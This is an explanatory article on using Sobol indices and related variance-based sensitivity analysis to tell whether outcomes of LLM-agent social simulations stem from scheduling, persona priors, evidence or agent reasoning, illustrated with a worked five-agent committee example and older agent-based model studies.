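# Variance-based sensitivity analysis of LLM-agent simulations: separating the effects of scheduling, priors and agent reasoning

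## What LLM-agent simulations are and why their results are doubted

An LLM-agent simulation is one in which large language models (LLMs) choose what each member of a simulated group does or writes. Each member, or agent, has its own prompt and memory. Researchers use these simulations to study how people cooperate, spread news or become polarized, and they often attribute the results to the agents' reasoning. Variance-based sensitivity analysis is one way to check such explanations. It varies a simulation's inputs together over many runs and measures how much of the variation in the results each input accounts for.

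Social scientists have built agent-based models of societies since the early 1970s. A programmer writes a rule for each agent, and patterns form as many agents follow their rules. In the best-known example, Thomas Schelling's model of 1971, households move when too few of their neighbours resemble them, and segregated districts result. Critics found such agents too simple to stand for people. Language models seemed to answer that objection, because they can read a situation described in ordinary words and respond in kind. The field grew quickly after a 2023 study filled a virtual town, much like the game The Sims, with language-model agents. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 31 March 2026 a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" returned 4,200 results for 2026. Single runs have also become large. One in *SocioVerse2* (2026)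 has 19,235 agents, lasts 15 steps and needs about 275,000 calls to a language model.

### How a run works

In one example simulation, five agents form a committee, discuss a question and then choose option A or option B. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary code builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. For the committee, the harness repeats the following cycle.

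1. A scheduler, the part of the code that decides whose turn it is, picks an agent.
2. The program assembles that agent's prompt from the instructions, a persona (a short description of the character to play), the agent's memory of earlier steps, and whichever messages from the others it may see.
3. The model samples a reply. It draws each next piece of text at random, with likelier pieces coming up more often, so the same prompt can produce different replies.
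4. The program parses the reply into an action. A message can enter the discussion as it stands, but a vote has to become an A or a B. A simple solution is to put a multiple-choice question to the agent, as the simulation in *Doing Things with Words* (2025) does.
5. The program updates the state: it adds the message to the transcript, stores it in the agents' memories, and checks whether the discussion is over.

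Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, formalize much the same loop. Their version first fixes what each agent can see, then who may act, and has a separate step for changes in the surroundings, such as a new rule or a new network link.

Published simulations implement these steps in very different ways. In the artificial social network of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, the program picks ten agents at each step, with some more likely to be picked than others. Nine of them only read a recent thread in which someone they follow took part. The tenth starts a new thread with a probability of one third and otherwise replies to an existing one. The run ends after 2,500 steps, with a survey of the agents' opinions every 250 steps. Each of these choices affects who can influence whom, even though none of them concerns how well an agent reasons.

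The table gives the terms for the parts of such a simulation, with the committee as the example.

| Term | Meaning | In the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One complete execution of a simulation from start to finish | One discussion and the vote that ends it |
| Outcome | The single number, computed from a run, whose variation the analyst studies | 1 if the majority votes for A, 0 if it votes for B |
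| Factor | An input that the experimenter varies from run to run, with a stated set of values and probabilities | The opening speaker, with equal odds for all five agents |
| Schedule | The rule for which agents act, when, and in what order | The agents speak one after another |
| Protocol | The rules for what agents may do and which messages they can see | One message each, visible to everyone, then a secret ballot |
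| Initial information | The facts or evidence that agents have before the first step | A note about A and B in each agent's prompt |
| Prior | An agent's tendency toward an answer before it interacts, whether it comes from training or from the prompt | An agent picks A when asked alone and without a note |
| Agent reasoning | An agent's use of the content of evidence, incentives and messages to choose its action | An agent moves to B because a colleague's fact outweighs its own |

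Li and Tao count scheduling as part of the model because it can change the agents' discussion even when the language models and the evidence stay the same. Programmers often treat it as a technical detail. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of schedule in Concordia, a simulation library from Google DeepMind. Under a sequential schedule, the agents take turns. Under a simultaneous one, they all act within the same step, like traders who submit their orders together. Under an asynchronous one, each agent can act at any time, as people do on social media. In a sequential committee, the fifth speaker has read four opinions and the first speaker none. In a simultaneous committee, nobody has read any opinions before the first round of messages.

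They raise a similar point about initial information. A common way to simulate a new regulation is to describe it in every agent's prompt, so every agent knows about the regulation as soon as it exists. We can learn little from such a simulation about how word of the regulation spreads.

Agent reasoning is defined by what an agent does with content. An excellent justification written next to a vote doesn't establish that the agent reasoned in this sense, because it may have voted as it would have without any evidence.

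### Why did the group choose A?

Suppose a run of the committee ends with five votes for A. In the transcript, the agents cite facts from their notes, answer one another and converge. A reader will probably conclude that the group weighed the evidence, and may be right. If so, the notes favoured A, the agents used them, and with the opposite notes they would have chosen B, whoever spoke first.

But the first speaker may have determined the group's choice. Its model happened to sample a message in favour of A. The second agent's prompt then contained only that opinion, and the agent agreed with it. By the last turn, the prompt held four messages for A and none for B. If the first message had favoured B, the same process would have led the group to choose B on the same evidence.

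A leaning can produce the same vote without any influence between the agents. It may come from the prompt, for example if the prompt names A first or describes the agents as cautious when A is the cautious choice. It may also come from the model's training, and if all five agents run on one model, their five votes may amount to one opinion counted five times. *Position: LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026) argues more generally that language models tend toward an "average persona" and so lack the diversity of real groups. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, discuss another problem with training, called data leakage. The models are trained on the social science literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interaction may be a published finding that the model reproduces.

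The transcript does not show which of these accounts is correct, because a model that leans toward A can also write a fluent argument from the notes. The accounts imply different outcomes under other conditions, such as a different opening speaker, no notes, or notes that favour B. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) describes the same difficulty in language-model groups of every kind, where loose prompts and undefined rules of interaction make it hard to tell real coordination from coincidence.

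Li and Tao argue that results "can be dominated by interaction protocols, scheduling, and initial information priors", but they do not measure how often this happens. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) did measure a related effect in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They found that changing the layout of a persona without changing its meaning could shift cooperation in a simple game by as much as 76 percentage points in one model and by about one point in another.

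### What the simulations are for, and how researchers check them

Anyone who wants to learn about real committees from the simulation needs to know what caused the simulated committee's choice. If it was the evidence, the simulation suggests that better briefing papers would help. If it was the first speaker, the simulation suggests that speaking order matters. If the model favored A from the start, the run provides no information about committees.

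Ye and colleagues list LLM-agent simulations that try to explain cooperation and the rise of social norms, others that test rules for content moderation, and a growing number that aim to inform policy and public health decisions. *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, warns that simulators may be put to high-stakes use before they have been validated, because the field has no agreed way to validate them.

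The most detailed evidence on current practice comes from Larooij and Törnberg, who searched the literature in March 2025 and kept 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact and the stated aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. For validation, 22 of the 35 relied mainly on subjective judgements by the researchers, paid raters or another language model of whether the simulation looked believable, and 15 relied on such judgements alone. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models, but the comparison often concerned something other than the mechanism under study. For example, showing that simulated posts read like human posts does little to validate a simulation of how a news feed affects sharing. One person coded all the studies, so the exact counts deserve some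 caution.

They also found that most of the studies rested on a single run, which is a worse problem for the question of causes. Because models sample their replies, two runs with identical settings can end differently. This variation between runs with the same factor values is called run-to-run noise. If the committee would choose A in six runs out of ten, a researcher who runs it once will report either A or B and cannot tell how close the choice was. La Malfa and colleagues note that many language models vary in their answers even when the user turns random sampling off, so fixing the models' settings does not fully solve the problem.

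Cost explains part of this. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation of 100 agents needs 100,000 model calls, which cost $5 per run with the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025 and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values of each of two inputs, with ten repeats per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which cost $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with the more capable one (the review gives half a million, which does not follow from its own figures). The estimate allows only 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, for each prompt, but an agent with a persona, a memory and a transcript to read needs far more.

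Some recent work is more careful. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) reports averages and spread over repeated runs, and its prompts contain no instruction that presupposes a result. The software in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) saves every run's full configuration, logs and random seeds (the numbers that start the program's random draws), so that others can see which choices went into it. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) described the methods for validating such simulations as nascent.

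Validation covers two questions, which Ye and colleagues separate into realism, whether a simulation resembles the world, and robustness, whether its conclusions hold under reasonable changes in its design. Sensitivity analysis addresses robustness. A simulated committee whose votes depended only on the evidence would easily pass a robustness test, but it could still behave unlike any human committee.

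### Changing one input or all of them

The obvious way to find out what drives the committee is to change one thing at a time. The experimenter starts from a baseline in which the notes strongly favour A and the group chooses A. The experimenter changes the opening speaker, and the group still chooses A. The experimenter then restores the original speaker and rewords the prompt to lean toward B, but the group still chooses A. Only a change in the notes changes the vote. The experimenter concludes that the agents follow the evidence and that neither speaking order nor the prompt matters.

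That conclusion holds near the baseline but may fail elsewhere. The opening speaker might decide every vote when the notes are evenly balanced, but the experimenter never changed the speaker with balanced notes. Statisticians call this an interaction between factors, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. (It is separate from the agents' interactions, which are exchanges of messages.) Changing one input at a time cannot detect interactions between factors, and its coverage shrinks quickly as inputs are added. With five inputs that each vary along a scale, the region spanned by one-at-a-time changes is less than 1% of the possible combinations.

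Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. For each run of the committee, the program would randomly draw an opening speaker, a prompt wording and a set of notes from lists the experimenter fixed in advance. After several hundred runs, the analyst estimates how much of the variation in the vote is associated with each factor by itself and how much arises only from combinations of factors. Sobol indices express these amounts as shares of the outcome's variance.

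Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues used a design of this kind, though with a simpler statistic. They randomised seven design choices over 595 runs, including the underlying model, the number of agents and the shape of the network between them. The effects of some choices added up, while the effects of others depended on the model or the size of the group. An experiment around a single baseline could easily have missed this dependence.

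The result of the analysis depends as much on the lists the experimenter draws from as on the agents. If every set of notes favours A about equally strongly, the evidence hardly varies from run to run, so it accounts for almost none of the variation in the vote, even if all five agents read their notes closely and voted accordingly.

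## How Sobol indices divide the variance of an outcome

Variance is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. It is zero when every run gives the same result and grows as the results spread out. With three factors, the arithmetic that divides variance into Sobol indices is short enough to do by hand.

### A committee with three factors

Suppose the experimenter varies three inputs to the committee, each with two equally likely settings, +1 and −1.

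- Speaking order (O): from the first agent to the fifth (+1), or the reverse (−1).
- Persona leaning (P): the wording of the personas tilts toward A (+1) or toward B (−1).
- Evidence (E): the notes favour A (+1) or B (−1).

The program draws each factor separately, so all eight combinations are equally likely. The outcome Y is the probability that the group adopts A under a given combination. (One run yields only a vote, so in practice the experimenter has to estimate Y from repeated runs.) The numbers here are invented:

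Y = 0.5 + 0.10·O + 0.15·P + 0.05·E + 0.10·O·P

| Speaking order | Personas lean toward | Y if the notes favour A | Y if the notes favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| +1 | B | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| −1 | A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 | B | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The term 0.10·O·P is an interaction between factors. Reversing the speaking order changes the probability by 40 percentage points when the personas lean toward A, and not at all when they lean toward B. Over the eight combinations, Y has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.045.

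### The share of one factor by itself

Sort the eight combinations by persona leaning. Y averages 0.65 where the personas lean toward A and 0.35 where they lean toward B. The distance from any single value of Y to the overall mean now has two parts: from the overall mean to the mean of its group, and from there to the value itself. Squaring the sum of the two parts produces a cross term, but the second part averages to zero within each group, so the cross term drops out. What remains is the law of total variance:

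Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)]

Here Xᵢ is any one factor, E[ ] with square brackets is an average (E alone is still the evidence), and the upright bar means "given the value of". The first term measures how far apart the group means lie. The second is the variance left within the groups. The first-order index is the first term as a share of the whole:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

For persona leaning, the group means lie 0.15 on either side of 0.5, so their variance is 0.15² = 0.0225. Dividing this by the total variance of 0.045 gives an index of 0.50. The same steps give 0.22 for speaking order and 0.06 for evidence.

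Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, describe the index as the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if one could fix the factor. The average matters because fixing a factor at a single value can raise the variance. Fixing the speaking order at −1 lowers the variance of Y from 0.045 to 0.005, but fixing it at +1 raises the variance to 0.065, because the persona leaning then has its largest effect. The average of the two is 0.035, which is 0.01, or 22%, below the original variance. *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, a textbook by Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), gives this possible rise as one reason to average over all the values of a factor instead of trusting a single one.

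The three first-order indices add up to 0.78. The remaining 0.22 comes from the interaction between speaking order and persona leaning, and measuring it requires dividing the variance more finely.

### Where the method needs independent factors

The finer division writes the outcome as a constant, plus one term for each factor, plus one term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the factors together:

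Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …

The constant f₀ is the mean of Y. The term for one factor, fᵢ = E[Y | Xᵢ] − f₀, is how much knowing that factor changes the expected value of Y. The term for a pair, fᵢⱼ = E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀, is the further change from knowing both factors, beyond their separate terms. The formula for the committee already has this form, with f₀ equal to 0.5, a speaking order term of 0.10·O, and a nonzero pair term only for speaking order and persona leaning.

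Squaring this sum and averaging gives the average square of each term plus twice the average product of each pair of terms. The variance divides cleanly among the terms only if all those products average to zero. For example, the product of 0.10·O and 0.15·P is 0.015·O·P. The program draws order and persona independently, so O·P is +1 as often as −1, and the product averages to zero. If the reverse order were mostly paired with personas that lean toward B, O·P would usually be +1. Part of the variance would then belong to the two factors jointly, and the analyst would need another rule, such as Shapley effects, to divide it.

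The argument is the same for any two terms, because one of them contains a factor that the other lacks. If we average over that factor while holding the others at any fixed values, the term containing it averages to zero, and so does the product of the two terms. This works because the factors are independent, so the distribution of each one is the same whatever values the others take. Hart and Gremaud (2018) set out this step explicitly in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*. The law of total variance does not require independence, so one can still compute each first-order index when factors are dependent, but the pieces no longer add up to the variance of the outcome.

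For the committee, the result is

0.045 = 0.01 (order) + 0.0225 (persona) + 0.0025 (evidence) + 0.01 (order and persona)

Dividing by 0.045 gives shares of 0.22, 0.50, 0.06 and 0.22, which add up to one.

A factor can be a choice among five persona texts or three language models, which have no natural order, because the decomposition applies to any set of inputs that vary separately, as Owen (2012) points out in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*. In Owen's account, the idea goes back to Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie's 1923 analysis of field trials, Wassily Hoeffding generalized it in 1948, and Ilya Sobol' reached the same decomposition by another route in 1969.

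Sobol' turned it into a method for sensitivity analysis in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), which appeared in English in 1993. A later summary, *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001), calls the indices "more or less evident". Sobol' considered the main breakthrough to be an algorithm that estimates them from a model's outputs alone. This matters for language-model agents because nobody can write down the formula that connects a prompt to a vote.

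### Total indices and groups of factors

Three factors have seven possible parts: three single factors, three pairs and one triple. Ten factors have 1,023, far too many to estimate or to read. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, introduced a shortcut, the total effect of a factor, which combines every part that involves it. The total index is

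STᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ means all the factors except Xᵢ. To compute it for speaking order, fix the personas and the notes and let only the order vary. When the personas lean toward A, Y then moves between 0.90 and 0.50 or between 0.80 and 0.40, and the variance is 0.04 in both cases. When they lean toward B, Y doesn't move. The average is 0.02, and the index is 0.02 / 0.045 = 0.44. Because the factors are independent, adding the part for order (0.22) to the part for order and persona (0.22) gives the same result.

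| Factor | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Persona leaning | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Evidence | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The total indices add up to 1.22 because the share of variance from the interaction between speaking order and persona counts toward both factors. Reporting the first-order and total indices for ten factors takes 20 numbers, and a gap between a factor's two indices shows that it acts in combination with others. Evidence has no gap because, in this committee, the notes move the vote by the same amount whoever speaks first and whatever the personas.

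A factor can matter even if its first-order index is zero. Suppose two of the agents hold opposite views and the rest follow whichever of the two speaks first. Let O be the factor for which of them speaks first, and P the factor for which of them has the persona that favours A. The group's choice might then follow Y = 0.5 + 0.4·O·P. Neither factor changes the average vote by itself, so both first-order indices are zero. Together they determine the outcome, so both total indices are 1. An analyst who ranked factors by first-order index would discard the two that matter. A factor is safe to discard only if its total index is zero or close to it, and then only for the settings in the experiment.

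The same definitions apply to a group of factors. The index of a group is Var(E[Y | group]) / Var(Y), which includes interactions between factors in the group. Its total index is one minus the index of all the remaining factors, so it also includes interactions with factors outside the group. Groups are useful in LLM-agent simulations because a real experiment may have several scheduling options, a dozen prompt wordings and many sets of notes, while the reader mostly wants to know how the design choices compare with the evidence. In the committee, order and persona as a group have an index of 0.94, although their first-order indices add to 0.72. Persona and evidence as a group have an index of 0.56 and a total index of 0.78.

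In a lecture titled *Sobol' Indices*, Owen (2016) interprets the two numbers in terms of control over the group. Someone who controls the group controls the first share of the variance, and the total index bounds the damage an adversary could do by controlling it.

### Analysis of variance and eta squared

Many social scientists already compute first-order indices, under another name, when they run an analysis of variance (ANOVA). ANOVA grew out of field trials like Fisher and Mackenzie's, which compared potato varieties under different manures. Owen's lecture uses made-up yields for four varieties and three fertilizers. The fertilizer averages differ from the overall mean of 123 kg by −13.0, −6.4 and +19.4 kg. Squaring and averaging these differences gives 195, or 48% of the total variance of 405. The varieties account for another 32%, and the remaining 20% comes from differences in how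 the varieties respond to the fertilizers.

In an ANOVA, the share of the total sum of squares that belongs to one factor is called eta squared. Saltelli and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that the first-order index is the same quantity. The two agree in a balanced design, where every combination of settings gets the same number of runs. Balance does in the data what independence does in the theory, since it keeps the sums of squares for different factors from overlapping. A reader with a balanced ANOVA table can therefore estimate a total index too, by adding up eta squared for every row that names the factor. (With few runs, chance differences between the cells inflate all of these figures.)

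Statistical software often reports partial eta squared instead of Sobol indices, which divides a factor's sum of squares by that sum plus the residual sum of squares and leaves out the other factors. The resulting values are not shares of the outcome's variance, and they can be large for every factor at once. Another common practice is to fit a linear regression without interaction terms. For the committee, its squared standardized coefficients would be 0.22, 0.50 and 0.06. These are the correct first-order indices, but the regression would count the remaining 22% of the variance as unexplained.

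### The shares depend on what varies

Suppose the experimenter rewrites the notes so that the favourable ones favour A twice as much and the unfavourable ones favour B twice as much. If the same agents respond in proportion, the coefficient of E doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, and the evidence contributes 0.01 to the variance instead of 0.0025. The total variance becomes 0.0525, and the evidence's share rises from 0.06 to 0.19, even though the agents read their notes no more carefully than before.

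The probabilities of the settings matter as well as their range. The table gives the shares for the same committee under five designs.

| Design | Order alone | Persona alone | Evidence alone | Order and persona together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Notes twice as strong | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Personas lean toward A in 90% of runs | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
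| Speaking order always +1 | none | 0.96 | 0.04 | none |
| Speaking order always −1 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

In the third design, the ranking of order and persona reverses. Speaking order matters only when personas lean toward A, and they now do in most runs. Changing the odds of each persona has therefore tripled speaking order's share of the variance.

In their textbook, Saltelli and colleagues model an epidemic in a village of 1,000 people. The inputs include the chance that a contact passes on the infection and the rate of contact between villagers, which have first-order indices of 0.49 and 0.41. If the villagers begin to avoid one another, which shifts the contact rates toward zero, the index for the chance of infection falls to 0.14. Restricting contact further lowers it to 0.05, although each contact is as likely to pass on the infection as before.

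The indices are not arbitrary, but they apply only to a particular set of conditions, which should be reported with them. If the input ranges reflect choices that researchers actually make, such as the persona wordings in published studies, the shares of variance show how much those choices matter in practice.

Hart and Gremaud propose a way to check, without new runs, how much an index depends on the assumed input probabilities. Their method searches for the change in those probabilities that would alter the index most, then recomputes the index by reweighting the existing runs. The method is for numerical inputs, but with lists of prompts an analyst can simply reweight the runs as if some prompts were more common. Reweighting can't help with settings that the experimenter never ran.

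In the extreme case, an input never varies, so its index would be zero however important it is. If every run uses the same language model, the analysis provides no information about the effect of the choice of model, and all the other indices hold only for that model. For example, the persona layouts that Ye and colleagues tested would get a large share of the variance or almost none, depending on which model was used.

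Holding an input constant can also change the shares of the others. The speaking order is fixed across runs in each of the last two rows of the table. With the same agents and notes, one experimenter would report that evidence accounts for 4% of the variance and the other would report 50%, and neither would see any interaction.

Sobol indices are shares of the variance, so they also don't show how large the variance is. The committee's indices would be identical if every coefficient were a hundred times smaller, although nothing the experimenter varied would then affect the outcome much. A report of Sobol indices should therefore also give the variance or the standard deviation. The committee's standard deviation is about 21 percentage points.

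### When variance is a poor summary

Suppose the outcome is the fraction of the five committee members who vote for A, and the factor is the schedule. Under the sequential schedule, everyone follows the first speaker, so the committee votes unanimously for A in half the runs and unanimously for B in the other half. Under the simultaneous schedule, the committee always splits three to two, equally often in each direction. The average fraction is 0.5 under both schedules, so the schedule's first-order index is zero, even though the schedule determines whether the committee agrees. The total index can capture this effect if another factor in the analysis determines which side wins. If chance within each run determines the winner, and the analyst averages repeated runs before computing the indices, the total index is also zero.

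Two-peaked outcomes like this one are plausible whenever agents imitate one another. The mean here, two and a half votes for A, is a result that no committee of five can produce. When an outcome has long tails, a few extreme runs can dominate the variance. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) discusses an example with two inputs and a strongly skewed outcome. The total indices of the two inputs are equal, but comparing the whole distributions shows that one input has more influence.

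Distribution-based indices make that kind of comparison. The best known is Emanuele Borgonovo's delta:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of the outcome over all runs, and f(y | Xᵢ) is its distribution when the factor has a given value. The integral is the area between the two curves, and delta is half that area, averaged over the factor's values. Delta is zero if the outcome doesn't depend on the factor. The PAWN index instead takes the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions, as *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) explains. Votes take only a few values, so their distribution has no smooth curve, but *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) gives a more general definition of delta that covers such cases. For the schedule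 in this example, delta is 0.5, the highest value possible for a factor with two equally likely settings.

These indices add little if the outcome is only whether the majority chose A. Such an outcome has two peaks by definition, but its mean is the probability that the majority chose A, which determines the whole distribution. The indices are needed for outcomes with more than two possible values, such as a vote count, a price or a measure of polarization.

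Their disadvantage is that the values for separate factors do not add up to one, so they can't divide an outcome between schedule, persona and evidence. The textbook by Saltelli and colleagues recommends variance wherever the application allows it, because variance can be divided in this way. Before relying on variance, an analyst can plot the outcomes separately for each setting of each factor. In the schedule example, two histograms would show the effect that the first-order index missed.

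## Choosing the outcome and varying the schedule and protocol

A single committee discussion yields many outcome measures, such as which option won, how many agents voted for it, and how often agents changed their minds. Each has its own variance and Sobol indices. An experimenter who computes them all before picking one to report can often find an outcome that the schedule barely affects, or one that it dominates. It is safer to write down the claim first, then choose the outcome that bears on it, before starting the runs.

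### From a claim to an outcome

An analyst who wants to know what decides the committee's vote, for example whether it follows the evidence, should use as the outcome whether the majority chose A, rather than whether it chose the option that the notes favour. Suppose the notes favour A in half of the runs and the majority always chooses the option they favour. With "chose A" as the outcome, the evidence has an index of 1. With accuracy as the outcome, every run scores 1, so the variance is zero and the indices are undefined. Accuracy is suitable when the analyst wants to know what causes the committee's mistakes.

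The choice of outcome also matters for claims about the discussion itself. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated town-hall debates about compulsory solar panels. At every step, each agent privately rated how far the others' statements conflicted with its own opinion and how much tension this caused, then decided whether it wanted to speak. Under rotating turns, a rise of 0.1 in an index of these ratings, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplied the odds of wanting to speak by about 4.3. Among agents that already wanted to speak, the ratings made little difference to who got the floor. The turn rule mattered far more, and the odds of getting the floor were 3.3 times as high when the quickest volunteer spoke as when turns rotated. A researcher will therefore emphasize the agents' ratings if the outcome is wanting to speak, but the turn rule if the outcome is speaking.

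The experimenter also has to decide beforehand how to handle runs with ties, unreadable votes or discussions that never end. Dropping these runs is risky if they are more common under some schedules, because the remaining runs no longer have the planned mix of settings. It is usually better to define the outcome so that every run has a value, for example by counting a tie as half a win for A.

### Five factors inside the schedule and protocol

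If "scheduling" is a single factor with settings such as "round-table debate" and "social media feed", a large sensitivity index is hard to interpret because the settings differ in several ways at once. The experimenter can set at least five parts of scheduling separately.

| Factor | Possible settings for the committee | How to sample it |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous or sequential action | All agents write at once, or one after another | Equal odds |
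| Speaking order | Any of the 120 orders of five agents | A new random shuffle for each run |
| Activation probability | The chance that an agent acts in a given step | A random value between 0.2 and 1, or a few fixed values |
| Number of rounds | One to five | Equal odds for each number |
| Message visibility | Full messages, votes without reasons, or only the latest round | Equal odds, or the frequencies in published simulations |

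**Simultaneous or sequential action.** A program can make agents act simultaneously even if it calls the language model for one agent at a time, by holding back the replies until every agent has answered. The only difference from a sequential round is that no agent sees the current round's messages before replying. The experimenter can therefore test the code by running the agents sequentially with those messages hidden. The results should match the simultaneous ones apart from run-to-run noise.

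Both arrangements are common. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language-model groups, lists dozens of systems that use one or the other and describes the weakness of each. In a sequential discussion, an early agent's error passes to everyone who speaks later. Agents that act simultaneously work from outdated messages, so they may repeat or contradict one another. Some systems add a summarizer that condenses each round for the whole group. This changes what agents can read as well as when they act, so an experimenter should treat it as a message-visibility setting.

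**Speaking order.** The program shuffles the agents' speaking order before each run and stores it. Analysing all 120 orders as separate settings would take far more runs than most experimenters can pay for. It would also be pointless if the agents all had the same model, prompt and notes, since swapping two of them would change only their names.

Most claims concern one position, usually the opening one. The experimenter can then shuffle the whole order but record only which agent speaks first, a factor with five equally likely settings. The rest of the order becomes part of the run-to-run noise. Because the full order determines the first speaker, the two indices obey an inequality:

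Var(E[Y | first speaker]) ≤ Var(E[Y | whole order])

A small sensitivity index for the first speaker therefore doesn't rule out an effect of who speaks last. If the agents differ in some relevant way, it may be more informative to label the first speaker by that difference, such as having notes that favour A.

The first speaker can be recorded as a factor if the program chooses the speaking order. If agents volunteer to speak, as in one condition of Yang and colleagues' town-hall debates, who speaks first is a result of the run, so the factor is the turn rule. Speaking order also exists only in sequential runs, so it is not independent of the choice between sequential and simultaneous action.

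**Activation probability.** At a probability of 1, every agent acts at every step. Grilo and Correia argue in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* for testing intermediate levels, because modellers usually compare only full synchrony with one-at-a-time updating. The probability can also differ between agents, as in the artificial social network of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues. A lower probability produces fewer messages unless the run lasts longer. To separate the effect of the probability from that of the number of messages, the experimenter can keep the expected number of turns per agent constant. For example, ten steps at a probability of 0.5 give each agent five turns on average, the same number as five steps at a probability of 1.

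**Number of rounds.** In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) ran 7,500 discussions in which agents agreed on a short label for an online comment. They varied the number of rounds (one to five), the group size (two, three or five agents) and the prompt wording (five versions), but kept the speaking order fixed. They measured agreement by the overlap in wording between the agents' final labels, from 0 to 1. Averaged over prompts and group sizes, agreement was 0.51 after one round, 0.58 after four and 0.56 after five. With the first prompt and two agents, however, it fell from 0.77 after one round to 0.51 after two, then rose to 0.78 after four, so an experiment that tested only one and four rounds would have missed the drop.

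Their table of averages is balanced, so one can divide its variance as in an ANOVA. Prompt wording accounts for about 71%, group size for 7% and the number of rounds for 4%. Chance and interactions among the three account for the other 18%. These are shares of the variance between averages, which is smaller than the variance between single discussions. The share for group size also includes the effect of changing models, because the larger groups contained models that the smaller ones lacked.

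**Message visibility.** Agents may see every message, only recent ones, only those from their neighbours in a network, or a summary. Showing votes without reasons is useful for testing claims about reasoning, because agents can then copy one another's conclusions but cannot weigh the arguments behind them. The order of messages in the prompt can also be varied, and it can affect the outcome even when all the agents wrote at the same time.

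### Simultaneous action in older agent-based models

Whether agents should act together or in turn was already controversial in the early 1990s. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a grid and had each play the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. In this game, a player always earns more by defecting, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. After each round, every player simultaneously adopted the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors coexisted in shifting patterns, which other researchers took as evidence that living in a territory favours cooperation.

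Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), changed only the schedule. They started with one defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, they reproduced the patterns, which were still present after 217 generations. When at most one player updated at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. They kept the average update rate the same in both versions, so the number of updates does not explain the difference. They argued that real societies have no global clock that makes everyone act at once.

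They also tested a defence of the original model, that simultaneous updating represents delays in information. When players updated one at a time but used outdated scores, cooperation survived and increased with longer delays. The effect of the schedule therefore depended on what players could see, which is a reason to vary timing and visibility together.

Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied that cooperators and defectors coexist over a wide range of parameters, including in continuous time, on irregular grids, and when the highest scorer wins only with some probability. This is compatible with Huberman and Glance's finding, since the schedule can decide the outcome under one set of conditions and not under many others. A one-at-a-time experiment around either baseline would have given a misleading answer about the schedule's importance.

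In a related game, the snowdrift game, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, and the schedule can reverse the effect of another factor. According to EvoLudo, a site with interactive simulations, placing the players on a grid lowers the average probability of cooperating from 30% to about 10% when they update simultaneously, but raises it when they update one at a time. If an analysis gave both schedules equal probability, the two effects would partly cancel, and the first-order index of the grid could be close to zero.

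Robert Axtell later studied a subtler difference in activation. In a model of how firms form, he compared a schedule in which every agent acts exactly once per period with one that draws agents at random, so that some act twice and others not at all. Changing the schedule reversed the relation between a firm's size and its growth rate.

Meysam Alizadeh and Claudio Cioffi-Revilla compared four activation rules in a model where 1,000 agents attract or repel one another's opinions. They also varied two thresholds that determine when agents do so, and ran each of the 36 combinations 25 times. Letting agents with extreme opinions act more often usually produced fewer extremists. Because the design is balanced, the sums of squares in their ANOVA tables can be used to approximate Sobol indices.

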